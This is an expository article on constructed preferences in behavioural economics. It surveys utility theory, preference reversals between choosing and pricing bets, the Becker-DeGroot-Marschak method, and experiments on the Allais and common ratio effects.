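# Constructed Preferences and the Empirical Psychology of Human Choice

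## What a preference is and what it would mean to construct one

Constructed preference is the idea, from psychology and behavioural economics, that people often have no ready answer when asked which of two things they want or what something is worth to them, and that they put an answer together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Standard economics assumes instead that a person arrives at each decision with a ranking of the options and chooses the highest. Since the 1950s psychologists and economists have tested that assumption with small gambles, coffee mugs and survey questions, and they have repeatedly found that people's answers depend on how the experimenter asks. They still disagree about why. The preference may not have existed until the experimenter asked, or it may have existed all along and been measured badly.

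### Rankings and utility

Both camps use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are always comparative, so someone who likes coffee has a preference only if they like it better than something else, such as tea. Someone who finds the two equally good is indifferent between them.

Economists usually require such a ranking to be complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. It is transitive if a person who prefers x to y, and y to z, also prefers x to z. Both properties are open to doubt. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be better or worse than the extinction of the giant panda. This person is not indifferent, because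 a small bonus on one side would decide the matter for an indifferent person but probably not for this one.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she likes better. Starting with A, she pays to exchange it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has her original stamp and 30 cents less, and the cycle can repeat. Cyclic preferences can therefore lose people money, though people may still have them. Indifference can also fail to be transitive. Suppose 1,000 cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker would be indifferent between them, but anybody can tell the first cup from the last and may prefer one of them.

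Columbia University's lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state that a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive exactly when each option can be given a number so that better options get higher numbers. These numbers make up a utility function. If someone ranks tea above coffee above water, then 3, 2 and 1 will do, and so will 300, 20 and 1, because only the order matters. Utility in this sense represents a ranking and does not measure pleasure. With infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function. The standard counterexample, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, is a person who gives one good absolute priority and looks at a second good only to break ties.

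Gambles need more. According to expected utility theory, people rank gambles by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose a ticket pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails, and a person's utility for money is its square root. The ticket's expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. A sure £25 also has utility 5, so £25 is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds exactly as good as the gamble. She would therefore choose a sure £30 over the ticket, even though the ticket pays £50 on average. The sizes of her utilities matter here as well as their order, because squaring them all would preserve her ranking of sure amounts but raise her certainty equivalent to £50.

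The formula rests on several axioms. The most criticized is independence, which Columbia University's *Expected-Utility Axioms (Von Neumann & Morgenstern, 1947)* calls the "substitution axiom." Under this axiom, if you like X at least as much as Y, you should like a ticket that gives X with some probability, and Z otherwise, at least as much as a ticket that gives Y with the same probability, and the same Z otherwise. This is because the tickets are equally good if Z comes up, and if it doesn't, the first gives you something at least as good as the second does. Philosophers mostly treat the theory as advice about how to choose, but classical economists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, often used it to describe how people do choose. Experiments can test that descriptive claim.

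### What a stable preference should not depend on

Procedure invariance requires equivalent ways of asking about a person's preferences, such as choosing, pricing and rating, to give the same ranking. In *The construction of preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic explains this with a comparison from his work with Amos Tversky and Shmuel Sattath. You can find the heavier of two objects by putting them on the two sides of a pan balance or by weighing each one separately on a sliding scale, and the same object comes out heavier both ways. Description invariance requires equivalent descriptions of the same options to give the same ranking. A further requirement is that removing an option the person would not choose should not change her choice. If she picks the fish from a long menu, she should still pick it when another dish is unavailable.

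The same argument supports all three. A stable ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the wording of the question, the format of the answer or the presence of dishes nobody wants. If the answer changes when only these things change, something besides the ranking affected it. Slovic writes that without the first two, no utility function can represent what the person is doing.

Some violations, however, are compatible with stable preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Erna, a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would have taken it had there been an orange as well. Her choice depends on the orange, yet nobody would call her preferences unstable, because taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two. Another guest stays when the host offers tea but leaves when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because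 he has learned something about the host from the second offer. An experimenter who wants to count a violation as evidence against stable preferences therefore has to argue that the outcomes really were the same and that the new wording or menu gave people no new information. A determined defender of stable preferences can nearly always find some new information in it, which is one reason these disputes continue.

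### Choices, prices and the problem of honest answers

Experimenters cannot observe a ranking directly, so they infer it from choices, ratings, or prices. The common prices are willingness to pay (WTP), the most a person would give to get something; willingness to accept (WTA), the least she would take to part with it; and the certainty equivalent of a gamble, the sure amount she values as much as the gamble. Prices are more useful to researchers than choices, if they can be believed, because they indicate how much more a person values one option than another as well as which one she prefers.

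Economists distrust answers that have no financial consequences, so they attach money to them. Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2007), in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, brought 24 people to a laboratory in York on five days, asked each of them several hundred questions about gambles, and at the end drew one question at random and played it for real money. The average payment was £34.17. Participants had a reason to answer every question honestly because any of them might be drawn, and since the draw came at the end, winnings on one question could not affect the answer to the next.

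For a choice this is enough, since the best reply is to pick what you want. For a price it is not. Ask someone the least she would take for her bicycle and she will name more than that, because that is how people sell bicycles. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a way round this in 1964. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method*, used a selling version that goes like this:

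1. The participant owns a virtual object and names the lowest price at which she will sell it.
2. A computer draws a price at random from 0 to 100.
3. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells and receives the drawn price.
4. If the drawn price is lower than hers, she keeps the object.

Say the object is worth 60 to her. If she asks 80 and the computer draws 70, she keeps something worth 60 when she could have had 70. If she asks 40 and the computer draws 50, she sells something worth 60 for 50. Asking 60 avoids both mistakes, because she then sells only when the draw is above 60. Her asking price affects whether she sells but not how much she is paid, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. The same argument works for a mug or a painting, whatever it is worth to her. But Karni and Safra argued in 1987 that when the object is itself a gamble, the proof depends on the independence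 axiom, so someone who violates independence may do best by naming a price other than her true value.

In practice, most participants fail to name a best price. Späth told people what the object would pay if they kept it, which was 60 experimental units in one group and 30 in the other. Only 10 of 75 people in the first group and 4 of 75 in the second named a best price. Most asked too much. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, had earlier run a similar test with an object worth $2, and about 17% answered correctly. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated their results, with about 8% answering correctly. Cason and Plott argue that many people mistake the procedure for an ordinary sale in which they receive the price they name. Another possible reason is that mistakes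 cost little. The most common answer in Späth's 60-unit group was 80, which on average costs less than two units, or about two euro cents.

The failure is not universal. A field experiment in Uganda, which Späth cites, found that about 86% of bids were rational. Even Späth's confused sellers asked for more when the object was worth more, an average of 73 compared with 54. The method seems good enough to rank objects but poor at estimating the value of any one of them.

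The episode matters for the larger dispute because the right answer was known in advance. Nobody constructs a preference for 60 units over 50, so people who misprice such an object are making a mistake. Some apparent evidence of unstable preferences may consist of similar mistakes, though the episode does not show how much. *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) reports that people still valued a thing more highly when they owned it, even if they had shown that they understood the procedure.

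### Noise

People also give different answers to the very same question. Hey and colleagues had each participant go through the same 28 pairs of gambles three times, and the usual way to model what happens in such data is to add a random error to the difference in utility. If the error follows a logistic distribution, the result is the logit rule:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[U(A) − U(B)] / s))

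Here s measures choice noise. When s is close to zero, a person almost always picks the better option, and when s is very large, she picks each option about half the time. Suppose s is 0.5 for the woman in the earlier example, who is choosing between a sure £30 (utility 5.48) and the coin-flip ticket (utility 5). She takes the money 72% of the time. If she is asked twice, there is a 40% chance that her answers differ, even though her preference hasn't changed. When the sure amount is £49, she takes it 98% of the time.

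So inconsistency alone proves very little. Many later disputes are about whether an anomaly, a repeatable pattern that the standard theory does not predict, is anything more than noise. The logit rule helps here because it implies that noise moves a single person's choices towards an even split but never past it. If she chooses A 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under another, this kind of noise cannot explain the difference.

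Random mistakes are harder to interpret in group choices than in one person's. Suppose 40 of 100 people strongly prefer A and always choose it, while the other 60 slightly prefer B but choose A by mistake 40% of the time. A then gets 64 choices, but would get only 40 without the mistakes. The majority choice changes even though nobody's preference does. This is a problem for experiments that show two groups different wordings, because the majority choice could differ between the groups only because one wording leads to more mistakes.

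Noise scatters answers, whereas bias pushes them all in one direction. Hey and colleagues tried to estimate the two separately for each method, using a normal error instead of the logit rule's logistic one. Buying prices were mostly too low, and choice did best when they counted noise and bias together. They could not reject the hypothesis that a single utility function lay behind both a person's choices and prices, as one would expect if people have stable preferences but report them imperfectly. But the study was small and assumed that choices are free of bias.

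### Three umpires, and three things "constructed" might mean

Slovic's 1995 article is the best-known statement of the other view. He argued that people's preferences are often constructed when they are elicited, not merely revealed. His main evidence was that people will choose one bet and then put a higher price on the other. He also cited work showing that a change of wording can change a choice. He limited the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes, surgical treatments and gambles. For these, he wrote, there is no "master list" of preferences to read from, so people use whatever strategy suits the task. They may start from a salient number and adjust it, choose the option that is better on the most important dimension, or ignore the features that the options share.

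The article opens with a joke that Tversky and Thaler (1990) had used in *Anomalies*. Three baseball umpires discuss how they call pitches. The first calls them as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Applied to values, the first umpire's view is that they exist the way body temperature does, and people report them as best they can, perhaps with some bias. The second's is that people know their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. Tversky and Thaler thought the research best fitted the third umpire's view.

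The phrase "preferences are constructed" has caused some confusion because it can mean either that people have no preference before they are asked or that they have partial preferences, which they complete in answering. Someone looking for a flat may be sure that she wants low rent and a short commute but not have decided how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth. She has to decide when asked to choose, and a different question might have led her to decide differently. The philosopher Robert Nozick, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that reasons do not come with weights attached and that deciding partly means assigning them. Both readings of the phrase conflict with the claim that people already have full preferences and report them with error.

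The strategies Slovic describes fit the middle position better than the last umpire's, because a person cannot choose by the most important dimension unless she already thinks one dimension is more important than another.

Each of the three possibilities would produce a different pattern of answers. If people have full preferences and report them with error, their answers should scatter around one ranking, contradictions should become rarer as the gap between the options widens, and choices, prices and ratings should agree once the analyst has allowed for noise. Clearer instructions and practice should reduce the errors. If preferences are partial, the methods should agree when one option is better in every respect and disagree when each option is better in some respects. The direction of the disagreement should be predictable from which feature the question brings to mind, and the disagreement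 should persist even when people understand the procedure better. If people have no preference beforehand, their answers to one form of the question should not predict their answers to another, however different the options are. It is hard to believe that people have no existing preference between £10 and £20, but much easier to believe that they have none about what to pay for cleaner air.

The difficulty is that an analyst who may add a separate bias for each method can reconcile almost any set of answers with a full, stable underlying ranking. But to call an answer biased, the analyst needs to know which answer is right. When Slovic describes people as "overpricing" a bet, he means only that the price is too high compared with their choices, and he declines to say that the choices show what they truly want. Späth could call 80 a mistake because he had set the value at 60 himself, but nobody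 has such a figure for a wetland or a surgical treatment.

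## Two bets: choosing one and pricing the other higher

Slovic's main evidence for constructed preferences was a contradiction that he and fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein found in people's responses to pairs of bets. In each pair, the P-bet offers a high probability of a modest prize, and the $-bet offers a low probability of a large one. People often choose the P-bet but then price the $-bet higher, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

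One of the pairs that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used had prizes in points, which participants later exchanged for money:

- P-bet: 35 chances in 36 to win 400 points, 1 in 36 to lose 100.
- $-bet: 11 chances in 36 to win 1,600 points, 25 in 36 to lose 150.

The two bets are worth almost the same on average, 386 and 385 points. One student chose between them three times and took the P-bet every time. He also gave his lowest selling price for each bet three times, asking for 500, 650 and 550 points for the $-bet and 400 each time for the P-bet, according to an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic. Random slips are a poor explanation of his answers, because he consistently chose the P-bet and consistently priced the $-bet higher.

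### The first experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic expected that people might choose one bet but price the other higher. In 1968 they had found that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the probabilities, while the prices they set depended mostly on the amounts of money. They built pairs in which one bet had the better probability and the other the better prize, and ran three experiments. The first two used hypothetical bets. In the third, participants played the bets on a roulette wheel and won between 80 cents and $8.

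| Prices and payoffs | Participants | $-bet priced higher after choosing the P-bet | P-bet priced higher after choosing the $-bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary | 173 | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real | 14 | 56% | 11% |

The third column gives the rate of standard reversals and the last column the rate of opposite ones. It is mainly the difference between them that needs explaining, since people who were merely careless would produce some contradictions of both kinds. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants made a standard reversal every time they chose a P-bet. Participants also rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and P-bet choices averaged 3.10 when the prices contradicted them and 3.06 when the prices agreed, so the reversals did not come from indifference between the bets.

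The second experiment used 49 more varied pairs, which let Lichtenstein and Slovic see which features of the bets affected choices and which affected prices. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The size of the loss had no such effect on prices. The bigger the $-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more people priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but this ratio had almost no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03).

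In the third experiment the researchers tried to rule out carelessness. They explained at length why it was best to give an honest price, asked every question three times, and reminded participants of their earlier answers before the final round, the only one that counted. Afterwards they interviewed 11 people who had reversed and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more gave in only when the experimenter described a money pump, in which she would sell them the $-bet at their own high price, swap it for the P-bet they preferred, buy that back at their own low price, and start again. (Later experimenters ran such trades for real.) The last two refused to change anything. One participant said that choosing and pricing were "two different models" and that he was content with both.

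In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern among gamblers who bet their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

### The economists' objections

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott did not believe this result. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003), a review of this research, quotes them as saying that their 1979 experiments were "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics." They listed many rival explanations. Most earlier participants had not played for money, so they had no reason to think hard. Those who did play for money had not known what their points were worth, and they played every bet, so expected winnings on one might have changed their attitude to risk on the next. People asked for a selling price might also have inflated it out of habit, as sellers do. Another explanation on the list was that the experimenters were psychologists, who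 have a reputation for deceiving their participants.

To test whether weak incentives caused the reversals, Grether and Plott paid one group a fixed $7 and let the other play for real money, with a single decision drawn at random at the end. The group playing for real money reversed more often. Its prices contradicted 70% of its P-bet choices, compared with 56% in the fixed-pay group. In a further experiment, they asked for the exact sum that was as good as the bet, without mentioning selling, and the rate of reversals barely changed. They concluded that the phenomenon was real.

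Others tried again with some success. In a 1982 study, Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel used play money with much larger face values, which participants later exchanged for a share of a fixed pot of Swiss francs. They found standard reversals after 45% of P-bet choices, against 67% for the same four pairs in Grether and Plott's data. In another 1982 study, Robert Reilly told participants the average payoff of each bet, which also lowered the rate. But standard reversals remained common in both studies, and opposite ones remained much rarer. These results suggest that better conditions can shrink the effect, though no study in this first round eliminated it.

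One remaining technical objection was Karni and Safra's point about gambles. The experimenters had mostly obtained prices by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, so someone who violated the independence axiom might show a preference reversal without having inconsistent preferences.

### Cycles or bad prices?

A person who chooses the P-bet but prices the $-bet higher might have cyclical preferences. She might prefer the $-bet to $4, $4 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Her prices and choices would then both match her preferences. Some theories allow such cycles, including regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what the other option would have given them. Alternatively, her preferences might be transitive when she chooses, but her prices might not match them.

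Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) by asking people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of cash. Suppose a woman has chosen the P-bet, but prices it at $3.50 and the $-bet at $5. The researchers now offer her $4 in place of each bet in turn. She can respond in four ways, and the percentages give the share of standard reversals that fell under each:

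- She takes the $-bet over $4, and $4 over the P-bet. Her prices were right and her preferences are cyclical (10%).
- She takes $4 over either bet. She overpriced the $-bet, since she said it was worth $5 (66%).
- She takes either bet over $4. She underpriced the P-bet (6%).
- She takes $4 over the $-bet, and the P-bet over $4. She mispriced both (18%).

Overpricing of the $-bet thus contributed to 84% of these reversals. The payment scheme also dealt with the objection about independence, because the researchers sometimes let participants play whichever of two bets they had priced higher. Only the order of the prices mattered, and participants didn't need to understand an auction.

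*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) points out a drawback of the same scheme. If only the order matters, participants have no incentive to get the amounts right, so it is risky to infer overpricing from them. The fixed sums may also have missed the range in which a particular person's preferences are cyclical. Loomes and Pogrebna avoided both problems by offering people repeated choices between a bet and various sums. They defined the bet's value as the sum at which a person chose each option about half the time. When they compared these values with direct choices between the bets, most of the reversals vanished, and those that remained were small. When the same people stated prices under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, the usual pattern returned strongly. This is good evidence against cycles as the main cause. Loomes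 and Pogrebna did disagree with the 1990 diagnosis on one point, because their participants overpriced both kinds of bet.

### Why prices favour the long shot

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman attributed the overpricing to compatibility. They hypothesized that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. A bet's prize is an amount of money, like its price, but its probability first has to be translated into money. When people choose between two bets, neither the prize nor the probability has this advantage.

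Lichtenstein and Slovic had already described how this might work. A person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the chance of not winning, usually by too little. The right adjustment is small for a P-bet, which leaves little room for error, but large for a $-bet. One participant, who had priced a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning, defended his price by saying it was less than half of the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was also much less than half, he admitted that he had not been thinking about the odds.

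If this is right, people should look at prizes more when they are pricing, and the pattern of reversals should change when they don't answer in money. Alós-Ferrer, Jaudas and Ritschel (2021), in *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, tested both predictions with an eye-tracker. Thirty students named selling prices for 120 bets, another 29 ranked the same bets in sets of six, and both groups then chose between the bets in 60 pairs. The average ratio of looking at prizes to looking at probabilities was 1.42 for those who priced and 0.73 for those who ranked. In the pricing group, standard reversals followed 46.8% of P-bet choices and opposite reversals followed 5.0% of $-bet choices. In the ranking group, these figures were 8.6% and 46.4%.

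The first pair of figures is the familiar result, and compatibility predicts the drop from 46.8% to 8.6%. Opposite reversals rose more than it predicts, since removing a bias towards the $-bet should leave the two kinds roughly balanced. Perhaps most of these students preferred P-bets, so that when they occasionally chose a $-bet it was often by mistake, and their rankings then contradicted the choice. People who looked at a $-bet more also overpriced it more, but this direct link between gaze and price was weak.

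### How far noise can go

Reversals could also come from people who have full preferences but report them with random error. Suppose a woman values the P-bet at $4 and the $-bet at $3.50. She always chooses the P-bet, but she states her prices inexactly, and the difference between them varies with a standard deviation of $2. She will then price the $-bet higher 40% of the time. A man with the opposite values will always choose the $-bet but price the P-bet higher 40% of the time. In this example, random error alone produces many reversals, equally often in both directions.

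Now suppose both also add $2 to the price of any $-bet. The woman prices the $-bet higher 77% of the time, because the extra $2 more than makes up for the 50 cents by which she prefers the P-bet. The man prices the P-bet higher only 11% of the time, because the extra $2 pushes his prices further in favor of the bet he chose. These figures are similar to the experimental ones.

Lichtenstein and Slovic had checked whether noise could do the job without the added bias. They assumed that a share p of true preferences favour the P-bet, that this share is the same in both tasks, and that each task records the wrong preference at some fixed rate. Let a and d be the shares of answers in which choice and price agree on the P-bet and on the $-bet, and b and c the shares of standard and opposite reversals. The assumptions then imply that

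p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side cannot exceed 0.25 for any value of p, but the right side did in all three experiments. The value of p that brings the two sides closest is one half, which would make the two kinds of reversal equally common, and they plainly were not.

The combination of noise and overpricing is harder to dismiss. Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Reversals*, used it to predict that choices ending in a reversal would be slow. Pricing errors are most likely to reverse the order of two bets when a person values them almost equally, and people are known to choose slowly between things they value almost equally. Among 141 students, P-bet choices that the prices later contradicted took longer than those the prices confirmed, under both payment schemes. For $-bet choices, the difference appeared under only one scheme. In a second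 experiment, the researchers replaced pricing with ranking, which made standard reversals rare, and choices that ended in a reversal were still slower.

These times support the idea that reversals cluster among close decisions, though the strength ratings from 1971, which were just as high for reversals, are hard to reconcile with it. The times are less useful for distinguishing a noisy preference from a partial one, because someone who has never settled how much probability she would give up for a larger prize would presumably also be slow when neither bet was clearly better. The model also assumes that choices are true and prices are distorted.

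In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) looked for people who know they have not made up their minds. They gave 175 students in China a P-bet with a 70% chance of ¥24 and a $-bet with a 25% chance of ¥80. In one part of the experiment, the students compared each bet with various sure sums and with various chances of winning ¥100. Each time, they could pay ¥0.10 to choose an option themselves or let a computer choose at random for free. Anyone with a clear preference should pay the fee. About 78% of the students left at least one decision to the computer, and 65% did so at least twice within a single task. The range of sure sums for which they let the computer choose averaged ¥1.35 for the P-bet and ¥4.74 for the $-bet, so they were much less certain what the $-bet was worth.

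That uncertainty might produce the asymmetry by itself. MacCrimmon and Smith suggested in 1986 that a person who is unsure of a price can go much higher for a $-bet than for a P-bet before the answer looks absurd. Shi and colleagues tested whether randomness was enough by simulating their experiment a million times. Simulations that used one pattern of randomness for both choices and prices produced fewer reversals than the students made, and a smaller difference between the two kinds. Simulations that used one pattern estimated from the choices and another from the valuations came close to the students' results. The scale of the answer also mattered. When students valued the bets in money, about 43% made a standard reversal and 5% an opposite one. When they instead gave the chance of winning ¥100 that seemed as good as the bet, about 9% made a standard reversal and 20% an opposite one.

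So procedure invariance fails here, in a direction predictable from the units of the answer. Truly cyclical preferences have much less support. People may still have a full ranking, which they reveal by choosing and distort by pricing. But we would then have to explain why choices reveal the ranking better than prices do, when the people in the 1971 data responded to possible losses in their choices that the same people nearly ignored in their prices.

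### Dictionaries, together and apart

One participant Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed gave a different explanation for his high price. He said the $-bet had seemed worth more on its own because "it wasn't being compared with something." The psychologist Christopher Hsee later showed that judging options separately rather than together can by itself reverse a preference, even when everyone answers in the same units. In an experiment he published in 1996, he described two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in like-new condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both would pay an average of $19 for the first and $27 for the second. People who saw only one would pay an average of $24 if it was the first and $20 if it was the second.

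Hsee attributes this to some features being hard to evaluate in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Next to a dictionary with 20,000 entries, 10,000 looks meagre, and the cover matters less. This result is weaker evidence against stable preferences than the two bets are, because people learn something new about dictionaries from seeing the second one. A buyer who wanted as many entries as possible all along could give the same answers.

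A bet states its odds and prizes in full, so showing a second bet beside it adds no information about them, but it might still draw attention away from a $-bet's large prize. Alós-Ferrer and Ritschel (2022) tested this in *Attention and salience in preference reversals*, with an online experiment of 256 participants and an eye-tracking experiment of 64. Participants priced bets either alone or with the other bet of the pair on the screen. Those shown both bets did look at the other one, and the more they looked at it, the less they asked for a $-bet. But the effect was small, and their preferences reversed just as often as those of participants who saw each bet alone.

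## The Allais and Ellsberg problems

People in the bet experiments contradicted themselves by answering in two different ways, once with a choice and once with a price. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described problems in which people can contradict expected utility theory through choices alone. The better-known one, as Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko set it out in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, starts with a choice between A and B:

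- A: 100 million francs for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500 million francs, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.

The other choice is between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of 100 million francs, otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500 million francs, otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. A guarantees a fortune, while B might leave you with nothing. C and D offer almost the same chance of winning, so you may as well choose D for its bigger prize.

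### Why A and D conflict

Suppose a woman prefers A to B and follows expected utility theory. With prizes in millions, her utilities must satisfy:

u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100) + 0.01u(0)

Subtract 0.89u(100) from both sides:

0.11u(100) > 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0)

Then add 0.89u(0) to both sides:

0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0) > 0.10u(500) + 0.90u(0)

The left side is now the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so she must prefer C to D however much she values the money.

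The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's main defenders, admitted in 1954 that he had at first preferred A and D himself. He changed his mind after rewriting the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If you ignore them, as the independence axiom allows, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Economists call the usual pattern the common consequence effect, after the shared column. Allais thought the column mattered, because under A it helps make the money certain.

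Someone who chooses A and D may still have stable preferences. She may have a complete and transitive ranking of gambles that gives certainty more weight than the expected utility formula allows, and choose A and D every time. Her choices would be stronger evidence against a stable ranking if she changed her answer, as Savage did, when the same options were presented as lottery tickets.

### Dividing the chances by four

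Allais's other problem has a simpler structure, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published the standard version in 1979. People choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. In their experiment, 80% of participants took the sure 3,000 in the first choice, but 65% preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 in the second.

If we set the utility of nothing at zero, someone who prefers the sure 3,000 has

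u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000)

and dividing both sides by four gives

0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000)

So she should also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000. The usual violation is called the common ratio effect because both probabilities shrink by the same ratio.

In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2025) re-analysed the original data from dozens of experiments on the common-ratio problem and compared the results with their earlier re-analysis of Allais's better-known problem. They counted an effect only where one kind of violation significantly outnumbered the other.

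| | Allais problem | Common ratio problem |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29 | 39 |
| Designs | 81 | 143 |
| Observations | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Designs with the usual effect | 46.9% | 59.4% |
| Designs with no effect | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Designs with the reverse effect | 19.8% | 10.5% |

The frequency of the usual common ratio pattern depended heavily on the experimental design. Cutting the common ratio from a quarter to a hundredth, as in Allais's own example, raised the pattern's probability by about 13 percentage points. The pattern was also more frequent when the middle prize was close to the top prize and when the prizes were large but hypothetical. Large real prizes seemed to make it less frequent, though this estimate was much less certain.

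Similar features strengthen the Allais effect. In one version from Kahneman and Tversky, with imaginary prizes of 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds, 59% of people made the usual pair of choices and nobody made the opposite pair. But when Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller used small prizes in a laboratory in 2012, only 4 of 79 people violated the theory in either direction with imaginary money, and 6 of 74 with real money. Moving from A to B takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives 10 to the top prize and one to the chance of nothing. Experimenters who split the probability evenly between those two outcomes have found the reverse of the Allais effect.

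Format is the feature that bears most on constructed preferences. Stating each gamble as a simple list of probabilities, instead of in stages or as frequencies, made the common ratio pattern 21 percentage points more likely. The prizes and chances are the same in every format, so this looks like a failure of description invariance. Blavatskyy and his co-authors suggest a milder explanation for the Allais problem, which is that people find the other formats easier to understand and make fewer mistakes with them.

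### How noise can imitate the effect

Scaling down the probabilities shrinks the difference in expected utility between the options, which makes mistakes more likely. Suppose a woman prefers the sure 3,000, and the difference is 1.2 times the noise parameter s in the logit rule. She takes the sure money 77% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four cuts the difference to 0.3 times s, so she picks the safer gamble only 57% of the time. If her errors are independent, she will make the usual pair of contradictory choices 33% of the time and the opposite pair 13% of the time, even though her preferences obey the theory exactly.

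Such noise cannot reverse one person's usual choice, but it can reverse a majority like Kahneman and Tversky's. This problem was the starting point for a new experiment in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024). In an appendix to a 2022 draft, McGranaghan and colleagues describe a population in which half the people prefer the safer option in both problems and half prefer the riskier one. If the first group chooses at random only in the scaled-down problem, and the second only in the original, 75% of the population will take the sure money in the original problem and 25% will take the safer gamble in the scaled-down one.

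That example is contrived because it requires each half to be confused by a different problem. If scaling down can only make people's choices noisier, the share choosing the safer option can fall by at most half. In Kahneman and Tversky's study it fell from 80% to 35%, slightly more than half, but with about a hundred participants the excess could be chance.

McGranaghan and colleagues therefore asked for valuations instead of choices. To use the classic example, a participant would state the sure sum she values as much as an 80% chance of 4,000. She would also state the sum for which she values a 25% chance as much as a 20% chance of 4,000. Under expected utility theory, the two sums are equal. Someone with a real common ratio preference should name a larger sum in the scaled-down task, because she needs more compensation there to give up the 4,000. Symmetric noise should not make either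 sum systematically larger. Among 900 online participants, they found no systematic common ratio preference. When the same people made ordinary choices, noise could produce the effect even in those whose valuations showed no such preference.

### The replies

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that this test depends heavily on the type of noise. If errors affect utility and the person is risk-averse, converting utility back into money stretches the high errors more than the low ones. Average valuations can then differ even for someone who obeys the theory, and with suitable noise they can differ by any amount. This is a fair criticism of the method, but it explains the result less well. McGranaghan and colleagues had calculated that, with risk aversion and the type of noise economists usually assume,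 the distortion would create a common ratio effect, but they didn't find one.

Another objection concerns noise in choices. The argument that scaling down causes mistakes assumes that people make errors in judging the overall value of each gamble. A person's attitude to risk may instead vary from moment to moment, while each of her choices follows expected utility theory. Dividing the probabilities by four would then not affect how often she chose each option, so any change in those frequencies would count against the theory.

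Echenique and Tserenjigmid propose counting a common ratio effect only when the majority switches, a test they show to be unbiased under both accounts. By this standard, 41% of the 143 designs show the effect and 7% show the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' choice data, the figures are 10% each. However, the test treats a population like one person, so it would count the contrived example above as a violation. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that analysts who allow for every such possibility will hardly ever detect a violation. They simulated 10,000 experiments on people who truly violate the theory, and the most permissive standard detected the violation in 3 experiments, while theirs detected it in 9,727.

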